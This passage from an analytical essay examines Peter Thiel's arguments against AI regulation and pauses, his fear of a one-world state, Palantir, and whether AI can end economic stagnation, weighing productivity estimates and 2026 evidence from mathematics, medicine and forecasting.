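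The argument goes roughly as follows. Some technologies could destroy civilisation, as nuclear weapons already could. A ban in one country achieves little if its rivals carry on, so frightened people will want a ban everywhere. Only a single global government, which Thiel calls a one-world state, could enforce it. Unlike an ordinary dictatorship, this state would have no foreign competitors that could overtake it and no neighbours its citizens could flee to. And if its authority came from having stopped dangerous technology, it could not let technology restart without giving up its reason to exist. Stagnation, which Thiel already blames largely on fear, would become permanent.

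He puts this in Christian terms. The Antichrist is the deceiver who rules the world before its end, and Thiel expects him to win power by promising "peace and safety". The alternative is Armageddon, a catastrophic collapse, and Thiel treats both as real possibilities (Fortune, 2026). Without the theology, this is a familiar libertarian argument about emergency powers that outlast the emergency. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls the talks he gave in San Francisco that autumn "surprisingly libertarian".

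History gives some reason to doubt that the choice is so stark. Thiel reminded Douthat of *One World or None*, a 1940s film about the atomic bomb, but the world has neither united under one government nor been destroyed. Governments signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and let international inspectors into their reactors. The arrangement is imperfect, and nine countries now have the bomb, but it shows that states can limit a dangerous technology together without merging.

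Douthat also objected that people would submit to such a ruler only if they believed AI was about to destroy them, and that AI would probably have to advance a great deal before they believed it. Thiel's scenario of permanent stagnation would therefore begin with rapid progress.

### Against rules and pauses

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Thiel attacked it at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reported that he accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. According to *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026), he reasoned that the Chinese Communist Party would not listen to the pope, so the rules could slow only the United States. He had defended big tech in much the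 same way at COSM in 2019, after reminding the audience that he sat on Facebook's board. He said then that the most likely alternative to Silicon Valley's giants was even larger companies controlled by the party.

This argument fits poorly with his fear of a one-world state. If China will ignore any rules, nobody can impose them on the whole world, so a world government is a serious danger only if China is at least somewhat likely to join it. Thiel could answer that American restraint would let China win and then build the one-world state itself. That fear is coherent, but it is about Chinese conquest, and the pope's wish for safer software plays a small part in it.

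Thiel also rejects any pause in AI development and, according to Seyfferth, wants to speed it up as much as possible. He made this argument in Nashville that autumn, in four Monday lectures at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee that took about six hours in all. The title of Motycka's *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* suggests that he did not settle who the Antichrist was. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes recordings of the first two lectures, which Politico obtained. In them, Thiel said that Barack Obama and the pope were using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has drawn many people into work on AI risk, had "brainwashed" a significant portion of those building the technology.

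Thiel's opponents propose much milder measures than the ones he fears. Obama had urged Democrats to develop a clear plan for AI, which is far from a world government. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Thiel can hardly call these men hostile to technology, but he could reasonably suspect them of wanting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. That objection would fit his 2018 argument fairly well.

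In *First Things*, a religious magazine, Thiel and Sam Wolfe cast safety researchers and climate activists as "legionnaires" who unwittingly prepare the way for the Antichrist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. Thiel's argument could still be correct even if it is convenient for him. Lichtenberg's other objection is more serious. If every regulator is helping the Antichrist, nobody can discuss whether a particular rule is any good, because a duty to report accidents and a worldwide ban on training new models would both count as helping him.

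### Palantir

Boing Boing mocked Thiel in 2019 for warning about surveillance when he had co-founded Palantir. Douthat made the point more sharply, suggesting that a ruler who used fear of technology to impose order might stop all further progress but be very glad to have what Palantir had already built.

Thiel said he obviously didn't think he was doing that. He then argued that the world had already submitted to a mild form of such rule for fifty years, because other countries defer to American regulators of medicines and nuclear power. He said nobody could simply design a small modular reactor and build it in Argentina. His argument doesn't answer the question about Palantir, and his example is wrong. Argentina began building a small reactor of its own design, CAREM, in 2014 under its own regulator, though the project later stalled. China connected a small modular reactor to its grid in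 2021.

He gave a more direct answer at Aspen. Palantir takes its name from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupt the wizard Saruman. Thiel pointed out that the hero Aragorn also used one and came to no harm, according to *彼得·蒂尔只相信一种自由* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu replies that Saruman also thought he could handle the stone, and that Thiel is building a new centre of power himself. Thiel's answer also concedes more than he seems to notice, because if everything depends on who holds the tool, citizens need some way to check the holder, which normally means laws and inspectors. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, repeated the objection after the Nashville lectures, noting that Thiel has the technology to help the state watch its citizens.

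### Whether the two fears fit together

Thiel's fears of 2018 and 2026 are compatible, and the first helps to explain the second. A government that wanted to know what every programmer on Earth was doing would need AI to watch them, and fear of AI would give it an excuse for that control. Thiel had described something like this at COSM, recalling a *Star Trek* episode in which a long-dead ruler's computer runs a planet of peaceful, docile people where nothing ever happens.

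The two fears support conflicting policies. Anyone who believes that AI helps governments dominate people has a reason to restrict some uses of it, but Thiel now treats restriction as the main danger. Some restrictions limit the kind of state power that he called communist, and do so without a world government. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, and the European Union's AI Act forbids "social scoring", which means ranking people by their behaviour and treating them worse for a low score.

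## Is AI enough to restart growth?

Thiel opposes any pause in AI because he sees no other source of growth, yet he expects less growth from it than most of its enthusiasts do. In the June 2025 New York Times interview "Peter Thiel and the Antichrist", he told Ross Douthat that AI was "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He thought it was about as big as the internet of the late 1990s, which had added perhaps one percentage point to annual GDP growth for 10 to 15 years. He wasn't sure that would be enough to end the stagnation.

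### What one point a year would do

An economy that grows one percentage point faster every year is about 10 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and about 16 per cent larger after fifteen. For the United States, 16 per cent of GDP is roughly the size of the German economy.

An extra point of GDP growth would also undo most of the productivity slowdown, at least while it lasted. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly after 2004 than in the postwar boom. Those businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, so if the whole extra point came from them and nobody worked longer hours, their productivity growth would rise by about 1.3 points. This would not make up for the growth already lost. If output per hour had kept growing at its postwar pace, it would have been about 60 per cent higher by 2019 than it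 was.

Thiel must mean more by stagnation than slow growth, because by his own estimate AI would end slow growth. He told Douthat that he wanted progress in more directions, including trips to Mars and a cure for dementia. His comparison of AI with the internet also suggests a broader meaning, because he counts the boom of the late 1990s as part of the stagnant period.

Thiel's wish for broad progress is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with his rule that progress has to be measurable. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he said he suspected that people who prefer vague measures such as happiness secretly agree with him that measurable progress is lacking. Breadth is rather vague too. If GDP grew at its postwar rate for fifteen years and Thiel still saw stagnation, his critics could suspect that he secretly agreed with them about measurable progress.

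His figure for the internet is probably generous. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology explained about two-thirds of the rise of about one percentage point in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Their estimate covered computers of every kind.

### Growth so far

American productivity growth had picked up by the start of 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, estimated in the Financial Times that February that productivity had grown about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average rate over the previous decade. He made the estimate after the government revised its count of jobs downwards, which meant that fewer people had produced the same output. GDP grew a little over 2 per cent in 2025, compared with 2.8 per cent in 2024.

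One good year is weak evidence because productivity varies a lot from year to year. It surged in 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and other businesses with low output per worker, and fell in 2022.

The GDP figures are also hard to interpret because they count what companies spend on AI as well as anything AI helps them produce. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a use for it. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. The true contribution was smaller, because much of the equipment came from abroad and imports are subtracted in calculating GDP.

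Thiel told The Spectator in December 2025 that if AI was a bubble, companies were building too many data centres and would see diminishing returns, as telecoms firms did after laying too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. But he said the returns might be high, because AI could automate some work and make other work more productive. His "macroeconomic placeholder" was that the boom would continue.

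Economists' estimates of how much AI alone will add to productivity growth differ by a factor of more than ten. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could profitably take on 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years, at an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than a tenth of a point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into the same formula that year and got 0.68 points a year. When they reasoned from electricity and earlier computing instead, they got between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. Thiel used the same kind of analogy, so it is unsurprising that his estimate of one point falls within that range.

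Estimates based on actual use fall in between. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers how much time generative AI saved them, and estimated in late 2025 that it had raised productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT came out, or less than half a point a year. Their method assumes that workers use the saved time productively. Anthropic used its Claude model to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and from this projected a productivity gain of 1.8 points a year over a decade. The company later cut this to roughly one point to account for tasks the model failed.

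All these estimates predate the models of late 2026, and Acemoglu's is the most out of date because he relied on experiments with much weaker models. If AI could profitably do 20 per cent of tasks and cut their cost by 30 per cent, his formula would give a gain of 6 per cent over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. That is still less than Thiel supposed. But the formula leaves out new products and faster research, which people who expect much more growth think will produce it.

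### Robots and the deficit

Thiel uses the federal deficit to test how seriously people take their own forecasts. He told Douthat that Elon Musk had predicted a billion humanoid robots in the United States within ten years. Thiel replied to Musk that, if so, nobody needed to worry about the deficit, because growth would take care of it, but Musk kept worrying. Thiel granted that this didn't prove Musk disbelieved the forecast, but he suspected Musk hadn't thought it through.

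The premise is sound. A billion robots would be about three for every American. If each did only a tenth of a person's work, they would add the equivalent of 100 million workers to a country that employs about 160 million. But the inference is only about what Musk believes, and it is weak even there, because someone who thinks the robots have an even chance of arriving still has good reason to worry about the deficit if they don't.

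In December 2025 Thiel told The Spectator that he didn't think AI was "big enough to solve the budget deficit". He added that the United States would be in somewhat better shape if it embraced AI and Europe rejected it.

His estimate from June supports him. The federal government borrowed about $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 6 per cent of GDP, and collected about 17 per cent of GDP in revenue. If GDP is 10 per cent larger after ten years and the government still collects 17 per cent of it, the extra revenue is 1.7 per cent of what GDP would otherwise have been, rising to 2.7 per cent after fifteen years. Even if spending doesn't rise with incomes, that would cover less than half of a 6 per cent deficit. Thiel also thinks AI might push up interest rates. Federal debt is about as large as a year's GDP, so a rise of one percentage point in the average rate would eventually cost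 about 1 per cent of GDP, more than half of the ten-year gain.

This matters to Thiel because he doesn't think a stagnant society can carry on as it is. He told The Harvard Salient that budget deficits and student debt assume a lot of future growth. Without that growth, people get ahead only by taking from each other, and inheritance becomes the main route to wealth. An AI boom the size of the internet's would delay these problems for some years, but on these numbers it would not prevent them.

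### The superintelligence cascade

Much larger forecasts rest on what Douthat called the superintelligence cascade, the idea that AI will become smart enough to turn progress in computing into progress in the physical world. On this view, nobody has to know how to cure dementia or build a better rocket factory, because AI will work it out.

Thiel replied that he didn't think intelligence had been the "gating factor", the constraint that sets the pace of progress. He said Silicon Valley was fixated on IQ, but the world already had a lot of smart people and was stagnating anyway. Either the problems could not be solved at all, as might be true of dementia, or something in society stopped smart people from solving them, and more intelligence would help little in either case.

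Some evidence supports Thiel. As the interviewer from The Harvard Salient pointed out, the share of Americans with a college education rose from 14 per cent in 1970 to nearly 40 per cent, while growth slowed. The number of scientists grew too. But these facts also fit the explanation he resists, that ideas have become harder to find. Chip companies kept Moore's law going by employing far more researchers. If that is the usual pattern, millions of cheap artificial researchers are what the other fields lack. Thiel's doubts about the cascade therefore depend on his belief that culture, not the difficulty of the problems, caused the slowdown.

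The effect of adding more smart people may also be a poor guide to what a smarter mind could do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. His win shows that numbers don't always make up for ability, although science is less like chess than AI enthusiasts tend to assume, since nobody can work out a patient's response to a drug by thinking alone.

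An example with invented numbers shows how a gating factor works. Suppose a new medicine takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Even if discovery took no time, patients would still wait eight years. In this example Thiel is right, and cutting the time for testing and approval by more than half would save more time than any amount of intelligence applied to discovery.

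But AI could increase the number of new medicines without speeding up trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough that two in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines.

Thiel told The Harvard Salient that the Food and Drug Administration should stop requiring double-blind studies, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the real drug, and let people use any drug that is safe. He had invested in psychedelic drug companies partly because patients can tell when they have taken a psychedelic, which defeats the blinding. By his account, the agency noticed the companies' strategy and became stricter about safety. His proposal would save years, but it would also remove the main way of finding out whether a drug works, just as AI is producing many more candidates to evaluate.

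He also suspects that the agency can't approve too many blockbuster drugs because paying for them would bankrupt the country. Recent approvals of obesity drugs are strong evidence against this. The agency approved Wegovy in 2021 and Zepbound in 2023, though both are expensive and treat a condition that affects about 40 per cent of American adults.

### Whether AI thinks conventionally

Thiel also told Douthat he worried that progress might need heterodox people who try crazy experiments, and that AI might be smart only in a conventional, conformist way. Douthat compared this to a Netflix algorithm producing endless passable films. Thiel agreed that AI might deepen stagnation in this way, but said he would still try it because the alternative was nothing at all. He took the fact that people were talking only about AI as a tacit admission that little else was progressing.

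The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against the worry that AI will be conformist. For about 25 years most computer scientists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis held that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with n, so that adding a fixed number of variables always doubles the work. Researchers had built many other results on it, and a conformist would have started by assuming that no faster algorithm existed. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof that a computer had checked, and people posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounted in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic published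 its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) and reported that its model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

Some results that autumn were less original. AI-assisted searches broke a record for elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (November 2026).

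Once a computer has checked a mathematical proof, people can accept it without trusting whoever found it, however original or unfashionable it is. Medical ideas can't be checked this way. AI can come up with a strange theory about Alzheimer's disease without a grant, but testing it requires someone to pay for a trial and someone else to permit it. Thiel complained to The Harvard Salient that only about 2 per cent of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, go to scientists under 40, although Einstein was 26 when he proposed special relativity.

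### Drugs, storms and driverless cars

Drug development is the best place to look for a cascade, and the early results are mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80 to 90 per cent of drug candidates discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the historical average. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That was no better than usual, though few candidates had got that far. AI seemed to have improved the design of molecules but not yet the understanding of disease.

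A later drug, rentosertib, is more encouraging. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design the drug. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over twelve weeks in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. The trial was too small and short to show that the drug saves lives.

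In materials science, a prediction can be far from a product. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 380,000 stable new crystals, and a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. When Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the laboratory's data in 2024, they concluded that it had made no new materials.

Manual skill may also be a bottleneck. In "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology", Hong and colleagues (February 2026) gave 153 novices tasks in a laboratory. Those with help from AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. The novices evidently needed more than good advice, though the models were already old by the end of 2026 and trained scientists might have used them better.

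In the physical world, AI has spread fastest where records are plentiful and mistakes are easy to catch. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in "AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center started using AI models in June 2025. This government agency adopted the technology quickly, probably because forecasters could run it alongside their existing models and compare the results.

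Driverless cars took much longer. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and first offered the public rides without a driver in 2020. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, and by the company's own analysis they had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. This is progress in the physical world, and in transport, the field Thiel complains about most. But the cars go no faster than other traffic, so they would not count as progress by his favourite measure, the speed of travel.

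### How fast the effects could come

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a view close to Thiel's from a very different starting point. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it has effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which fits the contrast between mathematics and medicine.

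They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI's risks, while Thiel wants to weaken the regulators that can keep inventions from reaching users. If they are right about the pace of adoption, deregulation would bring less growth than he hopes, because hospitals and factories would still have to reorganise around the new tools.

Other forecasters expect AI to improve too fast for any of this to hold it back for long. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. The group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

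That evidence comes from software, where a researcher can test an idea by running a program, without anyone's permission. Thiel told The Harvard Salient it was shocking how little universities had contributed to the AI revolution. He exaggerates, since academics developed several of its important methods, but private companies did build the leading models, and they didn't need a license from any agency first. Automated AI research could therefore move very fast without giving much reason to expect faster construction of reactors, which Thiel says can take 15 years to build instead of two.

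Still, an AI that beats experts at virtually everything would also beat them at designing trials, filling in licence applications and running construction projects. Those steps would still be required, but delays caused by a shortage of competent people would shrink. Thiel has never estimated how much of those 15 years is due to that shortage and how much is a legal minimum, and his doubts about the cascade depend on the answer.

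### What he told Döpfner

Thiel was still warning of stagnation in the first half of 2026. In March he told the French historian Emmanuel Todd that the world was in a technological slowdown or even stagnation. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June he called stagnation "very destabilizing" in the long term and said his generation was the first for which "things felt really stuck" (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Billionaire Peter Thiel stuns liberal crowd, warns democratic socialists will take over*).

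Three months later, Thiel apparently softened his position in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, which appeared on the podcast MDMEETS in September. According to CEO Interviews, a website that indexes executives' public statements, Thiel told Döpfner that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation. He still held that progress in the physical world had slowed since the 1970s, but he now saw a debate about whether AI was advancing too quickly.

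The site compiles its summaries with the help of AI and quotes only those three words of the concession, so its summary is weak evidence that Thiel changed a view he had held for fifteen years. The rest of the summary suggests that the change was modest. Thiel had always treated computing as the exception to stagnation, so he could decide that the exception had grown much larger without changing his mind about medicine or energy. He also told Döpfner that without a broad story of growth, societies become more zero-sum and more prone to extreme parties. He probably would not have said that if he believed AI had already restarted growth.
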